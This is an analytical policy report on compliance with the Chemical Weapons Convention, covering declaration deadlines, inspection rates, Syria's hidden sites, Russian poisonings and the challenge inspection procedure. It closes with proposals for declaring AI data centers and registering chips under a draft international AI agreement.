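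| Germany | Mostly private | 26 March | 28 March | On time |
| Ireland | Mostly private | Late (1 May) | Late (2 April) | Not by the deadline |
| Singapore | Mostly private | Late (5 April) | Late (4 April) | Not by the deadline |
| United Kingdom | Mostly private | 19 March | 18 March | On time |
| United States | Mostly private | 29 March | 28 March | On time |

Seven of the nine state-led economies (78 percent) met each deadline. Among all members with something to declare, 77 percent were on time for both 2023 and 2024. On these figures, state-led economies meet the deadline about as often as other members.

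The result depends on which countries count as state-led. Nine other countries whose governments own much of the oil, gas or chemical industry also declared activities for 2024: Algeria, Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Iraq, Oman, Qatar, Turkmenistan, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Adding them lowers the state-led group's on-time rate to 11 of 18, or 61 percent, compared with 81 percent for the remaining countries. This gap could be due to chance, and Iraq was only one day late. Still, the capacity hypothesis predicts that state-led economies will be late less often, and neither way of counting supports it.

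State ownership cannot explain why some Gulf monarchies met deadlines that others missed, because all of their governments own much of the petrochemical industry. Saudi Arabia and Qatar met all three deadlines. Kuwait and Oman missed only the first two, Bahrain missed the last two, and the United Arab Emirates missed only the last.

Forecasts of planned activity show no clear pattern either. The two governments with Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plants that filed late for 2025 were Hungary and Uzbekistan. The OPCW's list of governments that filed on time for 2026 does not include Belgium or Türkiye, which both filed within days of the deadline.

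Most delays are too short to matter much. Belgium's declaration for 2024, for example, arrived one day late. Some governments warn the Secretariat in advance that they will be late, as Denmark did for 2024 and Ireland and Singapore did for 2025. Kuwait's delay of almost a year was more serious, because the Secretariat had to plan inspections without current information about Kuwait's plants.

Iran filed early for two years and then missed the deadline for 2025, possibly because of war. On 10 March 2026, a speaker told the UN Security Council that OPCW visits in Syria were on hold because of "the conflict in the region" (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). The speaker was not discussing Iran's declaration. Iran had also filed its forecasts for 2026 on time the previous autumn, which makes it less likely that it deliberately stopped reporting.

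A declaration can be filed on time and still be poor. Uzbekistan met the deadline for 2024 with a declaration dated 5 December 2024, almost four weeks before the end of the year it was meant to cover. A country that stops filing may also not appear as late. Kazakhstan declared Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs for 2023 but had not filed for 2024 by the end of March 2026. It may have had nothing left to declare, or it may have failed to file a required declaration.

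### India's slow start

India's National Authority, the NACWC, dates from 1997 and is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, at the centre of government, according to Mondaq's *Ensuring Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*. For its first eight years, it had no specific law requiring companies to report. Parliament passed *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* in August 2000, but the government did not bring it into force until July 2005. Even then, the government held back two sections, one requiring producers and users to register and the other punishing those who did not.

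India's early declarations appear to have missed most of its plants. An undated count by NTI, a US group that tracks weapons programmes, gives 19 facilities for unlisted organic chemicals. NACWC's *Declarations* gives 360 such facilities for 2007 and 532 for 2010. Indian industry surely didn't grow fast enough to explain that increase. The two sources may count facilities differently, and the missing date makes it hard to tell how much of the rise followed the new law. By 2019 India was declaring 655 facilities of all types.

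Inspections in India also increased. NACWC's *Verification* lists 26 industry inspections in the nine years to 2005 and 393 by the end of November 2024. Only four of the first 26 were at OCPFs. Britain had about 140 OCPFs and received six visits to them in the same period, so India's low figure partly reflects a slow start to OCPF inspections worldwide.

India's 2000 Act shows that a government can have strong leverage over a plant without owning it. The National Authority can order a private company's plant to close or have its electricity and water cut off. Authorised officers can search a factory during the day without a warrant if they have reason to believe someone is breaking the law.

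India's state-owned plants are harder to compare with its private ones because the NACWC's totals do not separate them. The registration duty covers "every person" who makes or uses scheduled chemicals and does not exempt state companies. According to NTI, OPCW inspectors have visited several sites of India's state defence research organisation that were involved in the country's former chemical weapons programme, including one in Gwalior. India had declared that programme, so the visits show that a government can open military sites once it has decided to disclose them, but they reveal little about access to a state-owned fertilizer plant.

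India (2023) told other members that it had consistently cooperated with inspections, which it regards as confidence-building measures. India (2025) added that inspections must not impede members' economic and technological advancement. In the talks on how to choose Schedule 2 sites and how often to reinspect them, India (2026) wanted all members to agree to any change. These positions are close to China's, although much more of India's industry is privately owned.

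### How often inspectors get in

India and Britain both publish yearly inspection counts, which allows a comparison with China. The table uses 2016 as the normal year. Each declared total is the sum of the categories, and the British total is a count of organisations rather than sites. China's figure for 2020 and 2021 is an estimate.

| | Declared sites in 2016 | Industry inspections in 2016 | Inspections per 100 sites | 2020 and 2021, share of normal | 2022, share of normal |
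|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,347 | 28 | 2.1 | 7% | 54% |
| India | 608 | 24 | 3.9 | 35% | 92% |
| United Kingdom | 114 | 8 | 7.0 | 38% | 13% |

In 2016 a declared site in Britain was more than three times as likely to be inspected as one in China. This difference has more to do with the size of each country's industry than with who owns it. The treaty limits Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections to 20 a year in each country. India also reached that limit, in 2014 and 2017, but its inspections are spread over fewer than half as many sites as China's.

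In 2020 and 2021, China received almost no inspections, while India received about a third of its normal number, close to the rate in the rest of the world. Size does not explain this difference, and because India also has a large public sector, China's border policy is a better explanation than state ownership. Figures for a single country should still be read with caution. Britain received only one inspection in 2022, but the Secretariat may have just sent its teams elsewhere that year.

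### Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam

For Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, this comparison relies on filing records, which show what kinds of activity a government declared but not what inspectors found. Saudi Arabia declares Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs, but no Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 sites. Russia declares Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants, OCPFs and transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. Twenty-four governments, including China, India, Iran, Britain and the United States, declared planned activity at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, but Russia did not. Several governments accuse Russia of secret weapons work. If they are right, Russia filed its declarations on time but left that work out.

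For both 2023 and 2024, Iran declared Schedule 2 plant sites but gave no national total for Schedule 2 chemicals. The omission may be innocent, because a plant must be declared if it was active in any of the past three years, even if it made nothing in the latest one. Slovakia's filing for 2023 had the same gap. The Secretariat can check the plants' figures, but the public record shows only which forms the Secretariat received.

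Vietnam is the clearest evidence that a state with a permit system can still miss deadlines. A 2005 decree already provided for checks on licensed companies' trade figures. *Nghị định 38/2014/NĐ-CP* (2014) extended these checks to investment, production and use, so that officials could find and correct errors. The government replaced its rules again with *Nghị định 33/2024/NĐ-CP* (2024), which covers production, trade, reporting and inspections. The National Authority is the Vietnam Chemicals Agency, part of the industry and trade ministry, according to VietnamPlus' *Gov't issues decree on implementation of chemical weapon convention*. The agency has the kind of information that should be an advantage under the capacity hypothesis, yet Vietnam missed all three deadlines. The decrees do not show how many inspections Vietnam has received.

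### Why the United States was three years late

Members had to make their first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them. The United States' deadline was in May 1997, but it did not submit its industry declarations until 2000. Until then, American plants received no routine industry inspections, which annoyed countries that had already opened theirs.

Much of the delay came from the need for a law to make private companies report. Tanzman and Kellman note that a treaty automatically becomes part of domestic law in some countries, while others generally have to pass legislation first. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. The Commerce Department then took until December 1999 to issue detailed reporting rules, and companies still had to work out whether the rules applied to them.

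Inspections also raised constitutional questions. American law restricts searches of private premises, so the Act has the government seek a warrant if a company refuses to admit inspectors. Tanzman and Kellman explain that many countries treat trade secrets as property, which the government cannot take without due process and compensation. Since the OPCW accepts no liability for leaks, lawmakers had to decide what a company could claim from its own government if an inspector revealed a valuable process.

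A permit system avoids some of these steps because the company accepts the reporting duty as a condition of operating. China had permits before the treaty took effect, but permits do not require state ownership. Tanzman and Kellman found permit systems in Japan, Australia and South Africa in 2000. Other market economies relied on heavy penalties. Switzerland could fine a company up to a million francs for failing to declare, and Canada could impose a fine of 500,000 dollars or five years in prison. Far lower fines can be enough in China because its officials can withhold permits.

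Britain, a market economy, was ready on time. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, and the UK government counted 132 organisations that declared unlisted organic chemicals in 1997. British companies, like American ones, have trade secrets and legal rights. The United States needed legislation before it could declare, but that does not explain why it took three years.

### Legal limits on inspectors

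The American Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. The treaty allows no such refusal for routine inspections, and it lets inspectors at Schedule 2 sites decide whether to use outside laboratories.

India's Act similarly bars inspectors from sending samples to any laboratory outside India and lets the government refuse an inspection of a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" on grounds of national security or economic interest. Under the treaty, that term means a plant built or used to make chemical weapons. India's power of refusal is therefore narrower than the American one and should not cover an ordinary factory.

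The bans on exporting samples have probably had little effect so far, because inspectors rarely take samples, and when they do, they try to analyse them on site. The bans would matter after a suspicious result, when other governments would want laboratories outside the country to confirm it and the host could cite its own law to refuse to let the samples leave.

These limits are public because the United States and India put them in legislation. In a state-led economy, a ministry might impose the same limits by privately instructing a plant manager. The laws therefore show that market economies also restrict inspectors, but not that they restrict them more than state-led economies do.

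### Weighing the explanations

Administrative capacity explains some of the differences in punctuality. For 2024, 30 of the 35 OECD members with something to declare filed on time (86 percent), compared with 39 of the other 55 states (71 percent). OECD members are mostly rich market economies that can generally afford well-staffed offices. The OPCW offers training and individual help to governments that have trouble identifying declarable activities or collecting data, which suggests that it also sees capacity as an obstacle. But Denmark, Ireland and Singapore, which are rich and well run, missed three deadlines in a row. They probably could file a few days earlier but see little reason to.

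China, the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India met all three deadlines, even though a large industry means more forms to collect and check. Countries with many plants may have permanent staff for this work, while in a small country it may be one official's part-time job. The size of a country's industry has a much clearer effect on how often inspectors come than on whether the country meets its deadlines.

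Legal systems mattered most in the early years, when the United States and India lacked the laws they needed, and matter less once companies must report and officials routinely collect the data. The United States took a long time to pass its law but now files on time under it.

Political will is harder to measure, but it best explains why Britain was ready in 1997 and the United States was not. It can also change quickly. Kuwait filed its overdue declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026 and met the next deadline of 31 March, with no change in who owned its industry.

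These cases are enough to reject the claim that state-led economies generally file late or keep routine inspectors out, but not to show that state ownership has no effect. With only nine countries, one more late filing would change the on-time rate by 11 percentage points, and the countries also differ in wealth, size and relations with the West. Filing dates are also a weak test of the conflict hypothesis, which is about what governments leave out of their declarations.

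A better test would compare state-owned and private plants within one country, where the law, the National Authority and the treaty limits are the same for both. The Secretariat could try this with India or China by checking whether state-owned plants needed more corrections or had more unresolved issues after inspections. It could publish the rates for both groups without naming any company.

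## Undeclared activity and the challenge inspection

Filing dates and inspection counts cover only the plants that governments choose to declare. The treaty's remedy for undeclared sites is the challenge inspection. For decades, governments have accused one another of hiding chemical weapons, but none has ever used a challenge inspection.

### Syria's missing sites

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people. A state body, the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, had run Syria's chemical weapons programme. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the chemicals Syria handed over in 2014. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad's forces nevertheless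 continued to use chemical weapons.

From 2014 a special team in the Secretariat examined Syria's declaration. It raised 26 issues, many of them about agents and munitions that Syria might have kept back, and had resolved only seven when the government fell in December 2024. According to OPCW figures, Syria admitted under questioning to work on six undeclared warfare agents and to a substantial number of undeclared munitions. Inspectors also completed eleven rounds of inspections at two of the research centre's sites, Barzah and Jamrayah, with access to every room. They found two chemicals that Syria never satisfactorily explained, but no hidden stockpile.

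The OPCW used these powers to show that the declaration was wrong, and never accepted it as complete. But it could not find what was missing, partly because the government withheld information and partly because of the civil war.

After Assad fled, the new government let inspectors in and gave them documents and access to former weapons experts. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, and more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 the Secretariat had visited more than 20 of the undeclared locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared. Many of the rest may prove irrelevant, but if all the undeclared locations were part of the programme, Syria had declared only about a fifth of its sites.

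The search has produced a series of finds:

- In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying barrels buried in the ground, which contained a warfare agent. Samples from January 2026 showed a second one.
- In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.
- Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. It was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).
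- In early November a team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, as Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported for Syria's state news agency.

Inspectors can lose evidence even when the host is cooperative. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the authorities to leave them in place, and both sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. According to the OPCW, Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. Inspectors saw scraps there that may have come from them. Syria opened an investigation, but nobody can now test what the cylinders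 held.

Not every government accepts the findings. At the Security Council in June 2026, Russia's representative argued that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and that others should check its discoveries, according to the United Nations meeting record. Syria's representative called the discovery a "decisive turning point". The Syrian account is more credible, because Syria reported the bombs it had inherited even though they were an embarrassment, and then destroyed them under OPCW supervision.

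The members also restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, after suspending them in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). A lack of money may now slow the work more than secrecy does. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its 83 million euro annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause destruction work in Syria.

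The Syrian case supports the conflict hypothesis in one respect. The same government ran the research centre, wrote the declaration and escorted the inspectors, and outsiders learned the locations of the weapons only after that government lost power. But the hypothesis concerns state ownership of industry, and Syria hid military sites and a state laboratory, which countries with private chemical industries also have.

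### Novichok, epibatidine and Russia

Russia declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the last of it in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but the OPCW did not name a culprit.

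Both Skripals survived. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman who lived nearby, died that summer after handling a perfume bottle that had held the agent. An independent British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death, as Rampling told the Executive Council.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok-type agent in his samples, and the OPCW's analysis confirmed it. Members had added several Novichok families to Schedule 1 by then. The compound in Navalny's blood was not listed, but it was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

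Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs from South and Central America. Chemists have made it since the 1990s while searching for new painkillers, but they abandoned it as a medicine because the dangerous dose is too close to the effective one. The OPCW's Director-General described it as more toxic than VX, a Schedule 1 nerve agent, and confirmed that using it to kill would break the treaty.

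Russia denies responsibility in every case. It has argued that it destroyed its whole stockpile and that other countries know how to make Novichok, and Russian officials attributed Navalny's death to natural causes. The laboratory evidence is strongest for the Novichok cases, because the OPCW's laboratories tested the samples. The evidence for epibatidine comes from the five governments' investigations. Britain argues that Russia was responsible because only it had the means, motive and opportunity. This is an inference, but a strong one, because Navalny was in Russian custody.

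None of these findings identifies a laboratory that Russia should have declared. Russia is not on the OPCW's list of 24 states with planned Schedule 1 activity for 2026, so routine inspectors have no Schedule 1 facility there to visit. Its absence does not prove cheating, because a small research laboratory can fall below the declaration threshold.

Epibatidine is not on any of the schedules, so a laboratory could make a few grams of it without reaching any reporting threshold. If the laboratory's government intended to kill someone with it, the government would be breaking the treaty, but no plant declaration would have to change. An assassin needs only milligrams, whereas industry declarations are made in tonnes because they are meant to detect preparations for chemical warfare.

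### What the United States alleges about China and Iran

When China ratified the Convention in 1997, it declared that it had once run a small offensive programme and had since dismantled it. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* shows that American assessments of that declaration have changed repeatedly.

| US report | Assessment of China |
|---|---|
| For 2001 | Active offensive research, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile |
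| 2005 | Ability to start production in a crisis; too little information to tell whether offensive research continued |
| 2010 | Unable to confirm that China had fully declared its past activities |
| 2011 | Accurate declaration of the past programme |
| 2012 | No compliance issue listed for China |

The State Department gave little public evidence for these judgements. One exception, in 2010, was a spill of nitrogen mustard at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory. Nitrogen mustard is on Schedule 1, but doctors have also used it to treat cancer. NTI explains that the factory should have declared the chemical even if it existed only briefly as a step towards another product. The spill could have reflected a reporting failure at a drug company rather than a weapons programme.

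More recent US reports raise a different concern. In 2024 the State Department declined to certify that China was meeting its obligations, because of research on toxins and on "pharmaceutical-based agents", which are drugs such as fentanyl that can knock people out or kill them. It said that scientists at a Chinese military institute had shown interest in military uses of these drugs and had worked on making and testing them. Such research can also serve defence or medicine. Its legality depends on its purpose, which is rarely clear from a published experiment.

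China rejects the accusations and points to its long run of clean inspections. That record is accurate, but the American claims concern military research that may not be at a declared site. Outsiders cannot settle the question. The American assessments changed between 2001 and 2012, which is a reason to treat any single report with caution, although the changes could also reflect better information.

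Since the 1990s the United States has accused Chinese companies of selling weapons precursors and equipment to Iran, and it sanctioned several of them between 1997 and 2005. NTI suggests that local officials may be unwilling to enforce export controls against powerful state-owned companies. But the violations that China's commerce ministry has made public involved private companies. Either private exporters break the rules more often, or officials are more willing to expose them.

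The allegations against Iran are more specific. In 2024 the State Department said Iran had failed to declare a transfer of chemical weapons to Libya in the 1980s, some of its riot control agents, such as tear gas, and some former production facilities. The alleged transfer came to light much as the Syrian bombs did. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new authorities declared shells filled with mustard agent that he had concealed, and American officials concluded that Iran had supplied them.

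The State Department also suspects Iran of developing pharmaceutical-based agents for offensive use. Its evidence includes papers by Iranian scientists with military ties, and attempts by a military university to buy kilograms of medetomidine, a veterinary sedative, from Chinese exporters. The attempted purchases are stronger evidence than the papers, because the drug works in microgram doses and a laboratory would need far less than a few kilograms to study it. Iran denies having a weapons programme and often cites the Iraqi chemical attacks that killed and injured many thousands of Iranians in the 1980s. Those attacks give it a reason to study defences, but they do not explain the orders.

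### The search of the Yinhe

China's distrust of such accusations goes back to a fruitless search of a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*. In July 1993 the United States told China that the ship was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both are precursors for mustard gas, and thionyl chloride can also be used to make nerve agents. China investigated and denied the claim. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, Gulf ports refused to let it dock, and it spent about three weeks at sea near the Strait of Hormuz.

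China eventually agreed to a search at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials carried it out in late August and early September, with American experts advising the Saudi side. The inspectors opened the containers bound for Iran and then searched the rest of the cargo. They found neither chemical, and all three sides signed that finding.

China demanded an apology and compensation. The United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources. It has never publicly explained the error. The informants may have been wrong, or an exporter may have planned a shipment but never loaded it.

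Chinese officials and state media still cite the *Yinhe* when they reject American accusations about chemical weapons and much else. The incident took place after China had signed the Convention but almost four years before it took effect, so no treaty procedure governed it. Under the Convention, China could have insisted on a neutral team, a fixed timetable and a review of whether the accusation was an abuse. The case is therefore as much an argument for the challenge inspection as a warning about it, but China has treated it as a warning. In *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained of "politicization" and of votes replacing consensus, and asked members to settle disputes by dialogue.

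### How a challenge inspection would work

Article IX of the Convention offers a gentler procedure before a search. A government with doubts about another member can ask it for an explanation, and that member must answer within ten days. The government can also have the Executive Council ask on its behalf. If the doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members.

A government does not have to try any of this before requesting a challenge inspection, and the accused state cannot refuse the inspection. The government sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must name the site and the part of the treaty that the other state may have broken, and give the information behind the suspicion.

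The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Lawyers call this a "red light" procedure, because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. A "green light" rule, which would require a vote in favour, would let the accused state's allies block an inspection by abstaining.

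Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the rest of the timetable, which counts hours from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary in the request or proposes another |
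| Within 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits |
| Within 108 hours | The team enters the site |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The team inspects, unless both sides agree on an extension |

A host that uses all the time available can keep inspectors outside for 120 hours after it learns the location, which is also the minimum notice for a routine visit to an OCPF. In a challenge inspection, however, the inspectors are at the gate for most of this period. They can photograph traffic and search departing lorries, so removing a reactor or a store of bombs would be risky. But they may not search people or private cars, so someone could leave with as much agent as the Salisbury perfume bottle held in a coat pocket.

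Once the team is inside, the host must let it see enough to resolve the suspicion, but the host can use the same managed-access techniques as companies do in routine inspections. It may also insist that the team test samples only for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. An inspection for epibatidine, which is not a scheduled chemical, could therefore fail even if the team took a sample from the right bench.

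The accusing government may send an observer. The host can refuse the observer, but the refusal goes into the report. The team delivers its final report within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then decides whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its rights. If the accuser did, it may have to pay part of the cost. In the most serious cases, the members can take the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

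### Why no government has asked for one

Fear of losing the Council vote is a poor explanation for why no state has requested a challenge inspection. An accused state would need 31 of the Council's 41 members to vote to stop one, and even Russia and China together could not usually gather that many votes. When the Council demanded in July 2020 that Syria declare its remaining weapons, only three members voted against.

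The fear of finding nothing fits the cases much better. If a search finds nothing, the accused state will present that as proof of innocence, although it isn't. China has done this with the *Yinhe* for more than thirty years. The Syrian inspections show how easily a search can find nothing even when the accuser's suspicions are correct. Inspectors entered every room at Barzah and Jamrayah while bombs and rockets were at sites nobody had told them about. A challenge inspection covers one place, so an accuser needs to know the right site as well as the right country, and Syria may have had more than 100 sites.

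Governments may also hold back from requesting an inspection because the request must include information that could expose a spy or an intercepted telephone line. Syria and Iran may be examples, but there is not enough on the public record to confirm it. This explanation is weak for Britain. In April 2018 the British government published intelligence that Russia had made and stored small quantities of Novichok in the previous decade. It named the state institute at Shikhany as a likely place of development, but still did not request an inspection. An inspection might have found little, because the institute would have had weeks to clean up by then and the quantities were small.

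Britain also had to consider retaliation. Russian officials had suggested that the Salisbury agent might have come from Porton Down, the British defence laboratory a few miles away, and a British request for a challenge inspection would have invited a Russian one. The same fear probably discourages the United States from requesting an inspection in China, since each country has military laboratories that it does not want the other's allies to see. The American president's legal power to refuse inspections gives the United States another good reason not to make a request, since China could respond with one that the United States might refuse.

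Fear of retaliation cannot explain the case of Sudan, which has little power to strike back. According to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik on the OPCW's November conference, *The Washington Post* had obtained videos and documents suggesting that Sudan's authorities built a secret stock of chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drew up a list of targets. Sudan had told the OPCW in February 2025, well before the deadline, that it had no industrial activity to declare for the previous year. That declaration could be accurate even if the allegations are true, because chlorine is not on the Convention's schedules of chemicals.

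Members have responded to Sudan with milder measures. Some have asked for explanations under Article IX, Britain wants Sudan to publish the results of its own inquiry, and the United States imposed sanctions in 2025. The OPCW has offered technical help with an investigation, but the Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that the Secretariat has "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a situation. A search of a suspected store would therefore need a request from a member.

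Milder measures let a government express suspicion without staking its reputation on a single visit. Britain and Ukraine invited OPCW experts to test samples on their own territory, which required nothing from Russia. The three visits to Ukraine confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty forbids in warfare. But experts invited by the victim can identify a poison but cannot enter the laboratory that made it. Questions under Article IX depend on the accused government answering honestly. In 2021, 45 states questioned Russia about Navalny's first poisoning, and Russia responded with questions of its own. In 2026, Britain was again asking for full answers.

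The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating. A government planning a permanent nerve agent factory has to consider that a defector could give another member the address, and that inspectors could be at the gate within days. The OPCW keeps inspectors ready by training them in negotiation, access and evidence handling. But the threat of inspection did not stop Assad, and it is weakest against small laboratories. It also weakens the longer the right goes unused, because the first request in three decades would be an extraordinary accusation, and the government making it would need to be almost certain of what the inspectors would find.

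## Declaring AI data centers

As of December 2026, no treaty requires governments to declare AI data centers. A treaty modelled on the Convention would start with each government listing the data centers on its territory. The most detailed plans for such a list come from researchers, while China and the United States are still discussing much smaller steps.

### What governments have agreed and what they require

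After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced government talks on AI as a formal result of the summit. The United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September both governments confirmed the talks and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

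US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits computing power or obliges either country to declare a data center.

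The closest national rules serve other purposes. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report the location and computing power of very large clusters, or groups of linked chips, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since 2024 the EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year, but not their chips. The threshold should cover any site with more than about 700 H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia that draws 700 watts, though sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but that rule doesn't cover data centers.

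The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also escorts OPCW inspectors at American plants, issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 H100s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). American officials will learn about some foreign data centers with Chinese customers from licence applications, but the applications will not give them a list of the data centers in the United States or China.

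Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be tracked through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The US semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 version, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. That version covers chips in foreign countries, so it would not count those in American data centers. Legislators were still negotiating in November over whether to include the bill in the annual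 defence act.

### A draft agreement with a register of chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the upper limit to train its V3 model, so the ban would stop developers from repeating work they have already done.

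To make these limits checkable, each government would have to place every cluster above 16 "H100-equivalents" in a declared facility. The unit measures computing speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. Inspectors would therefore need to know about university laboratories and small companies as well as the campuses of the largest AI developers.

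The reporting duties are stricter than the Convention's:

| | Convention | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | Within 30 days | Within 120 days |
| Updates | Yearly, with separate forecasts for some plants | At least every 90 days |
| Contents | Site, activities and, for scheduled chemicals, quantities | Site, chip types, numbers, serial numbers where available, and connections between chips |
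| Transfers | Yearly totals for Schedules 2 and 3 | At least 14 days' notice of each planned transfer, even within a country, and approval before it happens |
| Disposal | No individual record for industrial chemicals | A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction |

Governments would file the register with a technical body like the OPCW's Secretariat. A council that at first had only the United States and China as members would supervise this body. Companies could keep their chips, but they would have to move any cluster of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to a shared facility and use it remotely. The draft also requires tracking new chips from the factory to a declared site. A chip factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

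Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement, and suggest steps toward it. In one early step, China and the United States would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers. The exchange could start without any limit on training, and it would give both governments practice in compiling a list before much depended on it.

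In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, compared several kinds of agreement. They judged that rules on what data centers compute could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. Counting chips is easier than checking what they compute, because chips are physical objects. But the group also assumed that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they do, a declaration that omits small data centers would miss some of the sites where large models can be trained.

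### Thresholds that age

Existing and proposed thresholds differ widely. The American export rule measures a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The table uses such conversions to compare the rules.

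| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000, depending on the length of the numbers |
| US export rule of 2026 | Performance score of 12 million | 760 |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | 700 at most |
| Draft AI agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |

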